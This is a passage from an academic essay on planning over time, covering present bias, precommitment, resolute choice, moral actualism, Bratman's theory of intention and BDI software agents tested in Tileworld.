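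White keeps the probability but limits what it can justify, and his limit sometimes conflicts with the formula. When q is 0.3, starting the original small job is worth −1, so not starting is better under the formula. The only reason not to start is to save the effort of the first step. Not starting has the same advantage over completing the job, so White's rule seems to exclude it as a justification. He accepts this result for a patient who expects to abandon a diet and therefore eats a pizza at lunch. It is harder to accept for a farmer who has dug three useless holes and doesn't want to dig a fourth. Hieronymi suspects that the pizza case seems bad partly because the patient finds the excuse just when he wants the pizza. The farmer, by contrast, can consult her record in winter, long before she has to dig.

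## When the future self will want something else

A farmer who looks over her record in winter may find that she always quits on the morning when the heavy work is due. A week earlier she preferred to finish, but that morning she would rather stay at home, although she remembers the plan and has learned nothing new about the water. Even if she can predict this change quite accurately, she still has to decide what to do about it.

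### How a preference reverses

Suppose somebody has to do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, point out that on 1 February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off. They call such preferences present-biased. In their model, a person gives full weight to the present and multiplies all later costs and benefits by β (beta), a number between 0 and 1. In February, both amounts of work are multiplied by β, so seven hours is still better. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight count as 8β, so anyone whose β is below 7/8 will wait.

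The same bias can break a plan in the middle. Say the first step of a job costs 1 today, the second costs 6 tomorrow, and the finished job pays 10 the day after. If β is 0.5, then

value of the whole plan, today = −1 + 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +1

value of finishing, tomorrow = −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.

The payoff counts as 5 on both days, but the second step counts as 3 the day before it is due and as 6 on the day itself. In the earlier examples, finishing looked better after each completed step because the agent had one less step left to do. That is true here too, but it doesn't make up for the extra weight of the remaining step.

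The plan looks worth starting today if β is above 0.25, but it will look worth finishing tomorrow only if β is above 0.6. People with a very strong bias therefore never want to start, and people with a mild one finish. Those in between want to carry out the plan today but will want to abandon it tomorrow.

Planning is dynamically consistent if the plan a person judges best now is still the one she judges best when it is time to carry out its later steps. The economists Robert Strotz and Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen studied cases where planning is not consistent in this way. In McClennen's example, someone resolves in the morning to diet and breaks the resolution at dinner.

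Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when such failures occur. He separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight, its date and its distance from the present. A person might give more weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or less because it is months away. Only the second reason weakens as the day approaches. Strotz proved that discounting for distance keeps plans consistent only if the rate is constant, so that each extra day of delay reduces a value by the same proportion.

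With a constant daily discount factor d, finishing the job will be worth −6 + 10d to the person tomorrow. Today, the same cost and payoff are worth −6d + 10d², which is d times as much. Because d is positive, the two values always have the same sign, so a person who thinks today that the second step will be worth taking will still think so tomorrow.

### Three ways of choosing

A naive chooser believes that her future self will have the preferences she has now. She starts a job, expecting to finish it, and quits the next day. A sophisticated chooser knows what she will prefer tomorrow. She works backwards, sees that she would quit, and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then finishes because she planned to, even though by then she would rather stop.

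| Chooser | What she does | Value of this course today | Value of what remains, tomorrow | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts and quits | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Never starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Starts and finishes | 1 | −1 | 3 |

If q is the probability that the planner will follow through, starting is worth −1 + 2q today. The naive chooser assumes q is 1, the sophisticated one correctly puts it at 0, and the resolute one makes it 1 by following through. Someone unsure which kind of chooser she is should start if she thinks q is above one half.

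Strotz called the sophisticated policy "consistent planning" and described it as choosing the best plan among those one will follow. This policy saves the chooser from wasting the first step, but foresight doesn't always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with a cinema that screens a different film each week for four weeks, starting this Saturday. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, to someone whose β is 0.5.

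First, suppose she has to give up one of these Saturdays to write a report for work. Without any bias, she would write it in the first week and miss only the mediocre film. The naive chooser compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. She makes the same mistake in each of the next two weeks and misses the best film. The sophisticated chooser also puts it off in the first week, but she knows that if she hasn't written it by the third week, she will put it off again. In the second week, waiting would mean missing the best film, which counts as 6.5, so she stays at home and misses the good one, which counts as 5.

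Now suppose she has no report to write, but has a coupon for only one film. A naive chooser plans to wait for the best film but gives in a week early and sees the great one. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would give in that week, so she knows that waiting past the second week would get her only the great film. In the second week she would value the good film at 5 and the great one at 4, so she would take the good one. Knowing this, in the first week she compares the mediocre film, at 3, with the good one, at 2.5, and uses her coupon on the mediocre film.

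This filmgoer predicts her later selves correctly at every stage, unlike the agent that settled for 1 unit of reward a day, which wrongly distrusted later selves that shared its goal. Her foresight makes her worse off because she has no way to make herself wait.

### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing but knows their song would lure him into danger, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz begins his paper with the lines in which Ulysses tells the crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz uses the term precommitment for this kind of strategy, in which a person either removes an option her future self would otherwise take or attaches a penalty to it.

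The penalty for abandoning the job could be quite small. Finishing will be worth −1 to the chooser tomorrow, so if a friend has agreed to fine her more than 1 as soon as she stops, she will carry on and never pay the fine. If the fine isn't due until the day after, she will count only half of it, so it has to be more than 2. With a large enough fine, the plan is worth 1 today instead of 0, so she would pay up to 1 for the arrangement. Alternatively, she could do slightly more than a sixth of the second step today. The effort left for tomorrow would then be less than 5, which the payoff outweighs, and the whole plan would still be worth almost 0.5 today.

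A naive chooser would pay nothing for these devices because she sees no danger of quitting. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore take their use as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie cites the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, even though keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he gave up interest by doing so.

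Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. If quitting might turn out to be the right decision, a penalty for quitting is better than making it impossible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the second step of the job will cost 20. Someone who couldn't quit would have to do it anyway, so the plan would be worth only 0.3 today. With a fine of 1.5 for quitting, she would still do the step at its usual cost, but would pay the fine and stop if it cost 20. The plan would then be worth about 0.7.

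### Sticking to a plan one no longer prefers

A resolute chooser can stick to a plan without ropes or fines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that rationality consists in following the *way of deliberating* that best serves one's concerns, rather than always picking the action that best serves them. Someone who deliberates afresh each day gets nothing from the job, while someone who sticks to a good plan gets 3, so on this view it is rational to stick to the plan.

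But tomorrow the resolute chooser still has to do something that she expects to leave her worse off by 1. She can't recover what she lost in the first step, and nobody will punish her for stopping. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it was best when one made it. If her preferences have changed, a defender of resolute choice has to explain why she should act on the old ones.

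McClennen and Gauthier's argument is strongest when the later self also benefits from being someone who keeps to plans. In the toxin puzzle, such a person would be a million dollars richer, though many philosophers still find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. The job gives the later self no such benefit. She would rather have been someone who quits, or who never started, so she gains from being resolute only if it also helps her with other plans.

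Michael Bratman appeals to how the person will see her choice at the end, though he also thinks there is some standing pressure not to reopen a settled plan. On the day of the payoff, she will be glad if she finished and regret it if she stopped. Bratman doesn't make avoiding regret an absolute rule, because regret can be misguided, but he thinks it isn't in ordinary cases of temptation.

When a person's present and future selves disagree, it is unclear whose view should count. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who live on the income from an estate. The eldest decides how to divide it, and each year the eldest dies. No brother is neutral, and Strotz doubted that respecting a person's own choices had any clear meaning here. He was still inclined to trust people's judgment about how to divide their money between future years, as long as none of those years was close.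 O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly judge outcomes from an imaginary earlier period in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally.

The figure of 3 for the resolute chooser comes from this long-run view. On the day before the job, on its first day and on the day of the payoff, the person in this example would favour finishing. She would favour stopping only on the day she has to do the work. That seems a fair reason to think finishing is good for her, but it doesn't show that she would be irrational to stop.

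Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think that resisting temptation may not require resolve. Someone browsing the web when she has a memo to write loses nothing by browsing for one more second, but she has to stop in time to finish the memo. She can do this without setting a stopping time if she sometimes does what the memo needs instead of what seems best at that moment. This works for projects made up of many small steps, none of which is essential. It helps less with a linear plan, where skipping the second step ruins the rest.

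In *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, Rabinowicz (2020) defends an intermediate policy he calls wise choice. He considers a different source of inconsistency, preferences that violate the standard axioms for choosing under risk. Unlike a sophisticated chooser, a wise one doesn't assume that what is rational at a later stage is independent of what came before.

### What Professor Procrastinate ought to do

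Moral philosophers also face the question of whether people should take their own future failings into account when deciding what to do. Actualists say they should, as a sophisticated chooser does. If Professor Procrastinate is asked to write a review but would never write it after accepting, actualists say she should decline. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended a version of this view in 1986.

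Jackson and Pargetter also say that she ought to agree *and* write the review, since that is the best longer course of action open to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they avoid contradiction by tying each duty to a different set of options. But they have to give up the principle that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. They also leave the professor with two instructions that she can't follow together.

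The most serious objection to actualism is that it lets people escape duties by having bad characters. It implies that Procrastinate needn't help the student, because she is the sort of person who wouldn't. In a more extreme case, a murderer could easily kill nobody but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, and actualism implies that he ought to kill the one.

Possibilists avoid this by saying that the murderer ought to kill nobody on either day, because he could do that. But they also have to tell Procrastinate to agree, however terrible the result would be for the student.

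A friend who knew all this would surely advise her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts that, but says good advice need not be true. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This explains what the friend should say, but it isn't much use to a planner advising herself, because she can hardly act on advice she knows is false.

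Possibilism can also excuse people from preparing to do the right thing. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he will give it only if he spends the evening reading a philosopher's arguments for doing so, which he finds tedious. Since he is able to give the money either way, possibilism permits him to play. For the same reason, it implies that people who could keep a resolution unaided have no duty to bind themselves to it with a fine or a rope.

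Douglas Portmore's securitism is a compromise. On this view, what a person ought to do depends on what she can secure now, meaning what she would go on to do if she formed the right intentions today and had reasonable attitudes. She ought to agree to the review and write it if a firm decision today would lead her to write it, even if she is about to agree with no intention of keeping her word. If no decision she could make today would lead her to write it, she ought to decline. The attitudes have to be reasonable because some ways of securing an action are too demanding. For example, a man has no duty to convince himself that his life depends on eating a healthy dinner, even if nothing else would ensure that he ate one.

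Under securitism, a person should start the three-day job if their resolve would last until tomorrow, and otherwise should not. Naive people would often misjudge whether their resolve would last.

Jacob Ross's example of Sally raises a problem for securitism. Sally has an excellent character now, but kidnappers are going to corrupt her. Whatever she intends today, she will kill at least one person in five years, though the right intention would keep her from killing a second. When the day comes, she will still be able to refrain from killing anyone. Securitism implies that, as of today, she should kill one person in five years, but that when the day comes she should kill nobody. A defender can reply that Sally can do nothing today to prevent the killing, and that she should treat a future she can't secure as she would treat somebody else's. That may be sensible planning, but it is strange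 to say that she *ought* to kill one person.

The philosopher Travis Timmerman distinguishes a moral "ought", which applies regardless of a person's failings, from a practical one, under which she should sometimes do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later. A planner deciding whether to begin needs the practical "ought", and she can use it while accepting that her weakness doesn't cancel her moral duty.

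### Willpower from self-prediction

Resolute choice would be easier to understand if the person had some reason, on the day, to do what she had planned. Ainslie thinks that predicting her own behaviour can give her one. He believes people discount future rewards along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, and β is a simplified version of this. In Ainslie's *Recursive Self-Prediction*, someone who repeatedly faces similar temptations makes decisions that resemble moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate than if both defect. The players are the same person at different times. Each wants the later ones to hold out but would rather give in herself.

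The solution is to treat today's choice as a test case for later ones. Suppose the chooser has reached the second day of the three-day job and expects ten more jobs like it. Each one she completes will bring 3, which she values at 1.5 today. If she thinks that finishing this job means she will finish the others, and that quitting means she will never start another, then she loses 1 by finishing but gains 15. Even if today's choice had only a one in ten chance of settling the rest, her expected gain would be 1.5, more than the 1 she loses. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie adds that hyperbolic curves stay relatively high at long delays, so distant rewards add a useful amount to the stakes.

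The extra motive comes from her forecast of her own behaviour, so nobody has to tie her down or fine her. Ainslie calls the process recursive because what she does now also changes that forecast.

This account has an obvious gap. If she knows her own preferences, she knows that she will quit the last of the ten jobs, because no later job will be at risk. Her choice on the ninth can't change that, so she will quit the ninth as well, and so on back to today. The filmgoer's patience unravelled in much the same way. Even without a known last job, it isn't clear why one lapse should make another more likely.

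Bulley and Schacter (2022) raise a psychological doubt, taking it as given that people don't consistently think through such choices with the bargaining logic an observer might attribute to them. Ainslie allows that the bargaining may be unconscious, but the mechanism then needs explaining. He also holds that this kind of resolve, unlike suppressing an impulse, needn't take effort. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reply that it always does, and that the apparent exceptions are habits formed through earlier resolve.

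Thinking of a choice as one of a series seems to help people wait for a larger reward, but much less than deciding the whole series at once. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes a study that Kirby and Guastello published in 2001. For each participant, the experimenters found two sums of money such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the immediate choice again and explained that it would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals, and that participants could choose differently each time. A third of them now chose to wait. When the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46 per cent did, though the sample was too small for that increase to be statistically significant. When participants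 had to make a single choice for the whole series, 84 per cent chose to wait.

Bénabou and Tirole fill the gap in Ainslie's account by assuming that people don't know how strong their will is. Their model covers two days, with two decisions each day. In the morning, the person either takes an immediate pleasure or tries to do without it. If she tries, she has to decide in the afternoon whether to persevere through a craving or give up. She learns from the craving how strong her will is, but she can't reliably recall the feeling later, so she has to judge herself by what she did.

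Suppose not trying is worth 6, trying but giving up is worth 8, and persevering is worth 14, minus 3 for the craving. In the morning, temptation makes the immediate 6 look like 9. In the afternoon, the craving feels like a loss of 5 to a strong-willed person and 7.5 to a weak-willed one. Before subtracting the craving, persevering is worth 6 more than giving up, so on a single day the strong-willed person perseveres and the weak-willed one gives up.

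On the second morning, trying is worth 11 to a strong-willed person and 8 to a weak-willed one, while not trying appears to be worth 9. A person who doesn't know which she is will therefore try only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that her will is strong. On the first afternoon, persevering gives a weak-willed person a net loss of 1.5. But if she gives up and remembers it, she will know the next day that she is weak, she won't try, and she will get 6 instead of 8. Because this loss of 2 is larger, she perseveres.

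Two conditions must hold for this to work every time. She must be at least 75 per cent likely to remember a lapse, because otherwise the expected loss is smaller than 1.5. She must also start out believing there is at least a one-in-three chance that she is strong. If weak-willed people always persevered, a clean record would not be evidence of strength, so it could preserve her confidence but not raise it. If her initial belief is below one in three, she sometimes gives in. The general result is that people with more faith in their willpower show more self-control, even if their actual preferences are the same.

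She gives in on the afternoon of the last day, because she no longer has a reputation to protect. If she knew herself, this would unravel her resolve on the earlier days too. Since she doesn't, it is still worth reaching the last day with her confidence intact. The model depends on her remembering what she did better than how it felt. If she could recall the craving exactly, she would learn nothing more from her conduct on the first day.

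Self-reputation also complicates the case for ropes and fines. If strict parents make a child behave well on the first day, her behaviour is no evidence of her own willpower. If she began with too little confidence, she still won't try on the second day, when nobody is making her. Left alone on the first day, she might have resisted temptation and gained the confidence to try again. So a device that helps someone carry out one plan can leave her less able to carry out the next one by herself.

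Relying on self-reputation has its own drawbacks. Bénabou and Tirole show that a person who badly fears looking weak to herself may treat every decision as a test, even when little is at stake or giving in would be sensible. This is most likely if her confidence is low and she can't easily check her own excuses afterwards. A man who once spent too freely may be unable to buy a good coat he needs, because he would count it as a relapse.

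## How intentions carry a decision forward

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a weak-willed person perseveres because a lapse would lower her opinion of herself. Most follow-through seems simpler. A farmer who decides on Monday to line her shaft on Friday usually does it because she has already settled the matter, with no fine or reputation at stake. Michael Bratman's planning theory starts from ordinary cases like this. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go and which organise their later thinking.

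### What an intention does

An intention settles what a person will do later and resists reconsideration without new reasons. Once the farmer intends to line the shaft on Friday, she stops asking whether to do it and works out how to get stone, mortar and a way down. When her sister invites her to market that day, she says no because she can't do both, without weighing one against the other. If she feels less keen by Wednesday, she doesn't reconsider unless something relevant has changed.

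Wanting to line the shaft would not have these effects. She can spend all week wanting both to line it and to go to market, knowing the two conflict, but she can't sensibly intend both.

A person with unlimited time and perfect powers of calculation might not need intentions, since she could work out the best action whenever she had to act. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, explains why Bratman thinks everyone else needs them. Deliberation takes time, and people have to coordinate their actions with their own later actions and with other people. Makowski also lists three things that Bratman thinks keep an intention stable. Acting on it changes the world in ways that favour continuing, which Bratman calls the snowball effect. Reconsidering takes effort, especially if it unsettles other plans. And people have habits that usually keep them from reconsidering.

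These habits make the later act easier to predict. Suppose the well will take 20 mornings, and each time the farmer reconsiders, there is a 3 per cent chance that a passing mood will make her quit. She has about a 54 per cent chance of finishing if she reconsiders every morning, and about a 94 per cent chance if she reconsiders only twice. With the higher chance, she can order the stone and borrow a neighbour's tools without first calculating how likely she is to use them.

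This kind of planning falls somewhere between programmatic and reflective. The farmer follows through on her plans largely out of habit, much as STRIPS's plans are carried out because of its programmer's arrangements, but she can also notice how reliable her habits are and take that into account.

Intentions vary in firmness. In Bratman's example, one person might reconsider an intention as soon as the world differs slightly from what he expected, while another would reconsider only after something like an earthquake. Makowski adds that people often drop an intention without reconsidering it, which the theory largely leaves aside. He proposes a further norm, "plasticity", that a plan should be flexible enough to suit the planner's surroundings.

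### Whether intending creates a reason

Suppose the farmer decides on a whim to dig where there is probably no water, and going ahead would lose her 1 on average. If having decided gave her a reason worth 2 to go ahead, the decision alone would turn a bad idea into a sensible one. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and many think it shows that an intention can't be a reason for doing what one intends.

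Part of Bratman's answer is that an intention can matter without being an extra reason. He evaluates people's habits of reconsidering by how well they work in the long run, and a particular failure to reconsider by whether it came from a good habit. Suppose rethinking a plan takes time and trouble worth 0.5 to the farmer, and once in 20 times she would find a change that gains her 4. Rethinking gains her 0.2 on average, which is less than 0.5, so she does better by leaving her plans alone. Digging the dry well is still a mistake, but she isn't irrational for failing to notice it.

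The snowball effect doesn't involve bootstrapping either. Someone who intends to fly and buys a non-refundable ticket has a new reason to fly, but that reason comes from the ticket rather than the intention. Similarly, the farmer has more reason to line the shaft once the stone is in her yard.

This answer works less well if she does reconsider. Suppose she sees on Friday that this is the one time in 20 when she should change her plan. It would be odd for her to continue just because people who leave their plans alone generally do better. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called a similar attitude in ethics "rule-worship". Niko Kolodny has questioned whether coherent plans matter in themselves, and suggests that caring about them may be a concern with "psychic tidiness". In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) accepts that the practical benefits of being a planner don't fully explain why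 the norms of planning should have force in a particular case.

### Governing oneself over time

Bratman also appeals to self-governance. A person governs herself at a given time if her actions follow from a coherent practical standpoint, which consists of what she cares about and what she plans. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) argues that governing oneself over a longer period requires governing oneself at each relevant time, with the right connections between those times. Ulysses successfully manages himself by having his crew tie him up, but he isn't governing himself while the Sirens sing.

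In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man in wartime has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay, then later changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision reflects something he values, so he may be governing himself both times. But if he keeps switching, which Bratman calls shuffling, he doesn't govern his life over time as fully as he would by sticking to one choice.

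Bratman compares the connections between a person's earlier and later intentions to those between people who act together. Suppose someone decides in the afternoon how to answer the questions she expects at an evening interview. In the afternoon, she intends her later self to carry out the strategy and fill in the details. In the evening, she intends to answer in line with what she worked out earlier. The two sets of intentions refer to each other and mesh, as do those of two people painting a house together. The comparison is only partial, because the later self can't influence the earlier one. Bratman thinks a closer parallel is a cathedral that several generations build. For the same reason, he rejects McClennen's idea of a bargain between a person's successive selves, since the earlier self will not be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

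Temptation is harder to explain. Someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that by the evening she will think it better to have several. If she keeps the resolution, she acts against her judgment at the time, which looks like a failure of self-governance. If she breaks it, she loses the connection with her earlier plan. Bratman suggests that she may also care about governing her own life over time. In the three-day job described earlier, finishing was worth −1 to the chooser on the second day. If governing herself over time is worth more than 1 to her, finishing is better from her standpoint that day.

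This seems to allow a little bootstrapping again, because her earlier decision now helps make finishing worthwhile. Bratman limits the effect. The decision matters because of something else she cares about, and other concerns can outweigh it. Following through also has to be something she won't regret when the whole plan is over, which rules out drinking Kavka's toxin and presumably digging the dry well. The remaining bootstrapping is mild and seems harmless in cases like the young man's, where a person has to choose between options she can't rank and then has some reason to stick with her choice.

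### Resolutions and a later self's trust

The philosopher Richard Holton understands a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. Temptation often changes what people think is best, so someone who has resolved not to drink at a party will probably decide to drink if she reconsiders once she is there. Holton therefore thinks it can be rational to tend not to reconsider resolutions, even when reconsidering would lead one to abandon them. Bratman agrees that this is often a good strategy, but he points out that people sometimes do reconsider when they are tempted and keep their resolution anyway, which a tendency not to reconsider can't explain.

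In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman asks how the strategy could look rational to the person carrying it out. A dieter facing a dessert tray may feel that her diet is unfair, and she would give it up if she reconsidered. As long as she doesn't reconsider, she makes no mistake by sticking to it. Her earlier deliberation seems to have authority over her present view, even though both are hers and the present view is the one she holds when she has to act. If she reconsiders and changes her mind, the earlier decision loses that authority.

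Hinchman argues that Holton's practical account requires too little of an intention, because it treats intending as a way of getting what one wants, and that Bratman's requires too much, because the person must be coherent over time in a way that gives the intention authority over the later act. He also thinks Bratman's appeal to regret needs refining. Any action might have bad consequences that nobody could foresee, so the test should be whether a person expects to regret having been *irrational* in following through.

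Hinchman compares intending to telling a story. He starts with a small child who piles up pillows while explaining that he is building a fort to keep out animals. When an adult intends to do something, her acting self is a character in the story, and the audience is a still later self who will look back on what she did. A dieter expects to feel like scoffing at the story when she reaches the dessert tray, but she also expects to find it believable as a whole and to be carried along by it. The earlier self in effect invites the later one to trust her, and Hinchman models this trust on the trust people had as children in those who cared for them.

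This avoids bootstrapping, since an invitation to trust someone isn't evidence that she is right. It may also help with the toxin puzzle, because a story in which you drink the toxin after collecting the money is hard to believe. But Hinchman mostly explains what a person has to expect when she forms an intention. He only sketches why it would be rational for the later self, such as the dieter in front of the tray, to accept the invitation.

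### Intentions in software

Computer scientists adopted Bratman's theory because programs that work in changing conditions also have to decide when to reconsider their plans. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a system called OASIS, which was then on trial at Sydney airport. It calculated arrival times for incoming aircraft, put the aircraft in order and issued instructions for meeting those times. The wind could change while the system was calculating or while the aircraft were carrying out its instructions.

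A system that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, but it might spend so long calculating that its answers were out of date. An ordinary program would run to the end whatever happened and might keep following a schedule that no longer worked. Rao and Georgeff's solution was to store the chosen course of action separately and reconsider it only from time to time. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) system therefore records its beliefs (information about the world), its desires (objectives it could pursue) and its intentions (courses of action it has selected).

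The system runs in a loop. It generates options in response to recent events, adds the ones it selects to its intentions, and performs any action that is now due. It then checks for new events and drops the intentions it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil. In practical versions, programmers supply a library of plans, each specifying what triggers it and what must be true before it can start.

How long the system keeps an intention depends on its commitment strategy. Rao and Georgeff (1991) define three strategies in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. The table shows what each would be worth for the small three-step job, where each step costs 2 and the result is worth 20. It assumes that at each of the two later steps, there is a 90 per cent chance that the job is still possible and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that the agent still wants the result.

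| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | Value of starting |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | 10.2 |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | 10.8 |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | 5.9 |

The blind agent does slightly worse than the single-minded one because it keeps spending effort on steps that can't succeed. The open-minded agent also gives up when success becomes impossible, since Rao and Georgeff don't let an agent have a goal that it believes is out of reach. It scores lowest because it often stops wanting the result. But these values are based on what the agent wants at the outset, and an agent whose goals had changed for good reason might be glad to stop. Open-mindedness makes the agent's later actions harder to rely on when planning, but it also keeps the agent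 from finishing things that nobody wants any more.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually *believe* it has succeeded. The proof assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has achieved it, so it must eventually form that belief, whether or not the belief is true. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are accurate. For the other two strategies, they must also assume that the agent keeps believing success is possible, or keeps the goal, until it believes it has succeeded. An agent that is part of the world can't guarantee either.

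They also allow mixed strategies. An agent could be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, so it could change its goals but would not keep looking for better ways to reach them. The part of OASIS that put aircraft in order was single-minded. It kept to a chosen sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It didn't start again when the wind changed if all the aircraft could still meet the schedule.

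### Reconsidering in a changing world

Whether this sort of commitment helps an agent is partly an empirical question. Researchers have tested it in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by carrying tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as the agent works, at rates the experimenter chooses. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) proposed that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend heavily on the environment. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment to existing goals could improve an agent's performance.

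In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended this work in a version of Tileworld with more to think about. The agent now also had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment with the world changing at 11 different speeds. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. She ran 51 trials of each combination, nearly 8,000 in total, and each lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

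More committed agents generally scored higher. The most committed agent outperformed the least committed one by a statistically significant margin at nine of the 11 speeds, but not at the slowest or the fastest. The benefit of commitment rose as the world sped up, peaked at middling speeds and then fell. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed didn't help it further.

| Speed of change | t statistic for the difference between the most and least committed agents |
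|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The t statistic is the difference between the two average scores divided by a measure of its uncertainty, so it measures how clear the difference is rather than how large. Pollack explains the pattern with two opposing effects. In a slow world, an agent has few new options to consider and plenty of time to consider them, so it saves little by ignoring them. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity, because the agent completes a smaller share of the available tasks. At the highest speed, both agents did so badly that their scores differed little.

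The Tileworld experiments support Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time can gain by leaving its plans alone, even if it sometimes misses a better option. They also give some support to Makowski, since how much an agent gains depends on its surroundings. The result probably depends on how much an agent's thinking delays its actions. A farmer who can reconsider her plans over breakfast loses much less by doing so than an agent that has to stand still to think. The experiments don't test willpower, since Tileworld agents don't get tempted.

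### Long projects as a series of next acts

Some philosophers doubt that intentions explain much of what people do. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, identifies intentions with pairs of desires and beliefs. Chandra Sripada, in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), proposes that people act by consulting the values they attach to their options each time they choose. On this view, a long project is a series of decisions about what to do next, and it holds together because those values stay much the same. The farmer lines the shaft on Friday because that still seems the most valuable thing to do, and her decision on Monday explains very little.

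This view resembles reinforcement learning, especially where the agent uses a model of its surroundings to simulate the results of its actions. Several papers for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology argue about how far the resemblance goes. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* draws on reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman. If planning means simulating future decisions and their results, then it is part of deciding, not a search for the means to an end people have already settled on. In experiments where one choice affects which options come next, people's first choices reflect both which options are likely to follow and how valuable those options are.

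This seems right about many decisions. A farmer can't sensibly decide to have a well before she has some idea of how to dig it and what that would cost. But Bratman can accept that people consider some of the means in advance, because his claim that plans are partial concerns the means they haven't yet chosen. The experiments show that people look ahead when they choose, but not what happens to a decision in the days or months before someone acts on it.

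*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* defends distant intentions with the case of someone who has to do something unpleasant before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the risk that something will prevent her from doing it increases as the week goes on. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it. The paper considers three ways reinforcement learning might explain this and rejects all of them.

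One explanation is that her choice reveals her real preferences, so if she acts on Monday, the task can't have been so unpleasant. This denies that she had any temptation to resist. Another explanation is that she calculates the growing risk of delay. Suppose doing the task has a value of −6, the reward next week has a value of 40, and she gives anything after today half its weight. Doing the task today is worth −6 + 20 = 14. If she were certain to do it tomorrow, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (40 − 6) = 17. She therefore puts it off unless there is more than about an 18 per cent chance that something will stop her tomorrow. This could explain why she finally acts on Thursday, but not why she acts on Monday, when the risk is small.

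The remaining, more promising explanation is that she rehearses the early action in her imagination until the whole sequence becomes a single unit. This resembles how STRIPS stores a finished plan and later uses it as one action. But if she stores such a unit on Sunday and carries it out on Monday without evaluating each step again, it is hard to see how the unit differs from an intention.

*Beyond Deliberation* (2026) tries to combine the two views. Its example is someone who decides on a career and never reconsiders, but finds months later that the plan no longer motivates her. The paper suggests that her memory has been changing the intention. Replaying past experiences changes how valuable the career seems, feelings become attached to it, and the plan becomes less detailed and more abstract. She deliberates again only when these changes are large enough to justify the effort. If this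 is right, an intention can stop motivating someone even though she has good habits of reconsideration, because those habits govern only what she does when she thinks about the intention.

The same paper points out that an intention, unlike values alone, can exclude an option before the person works out how valuable it is, even one she would value highly. As her plan becomes more abstract, it may exclude fewer options. Someone who began by wanting a particular job may come to want a certain kind of career, and a similar job in another city then becomes worth considering.

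### What an intention adds to a ranking

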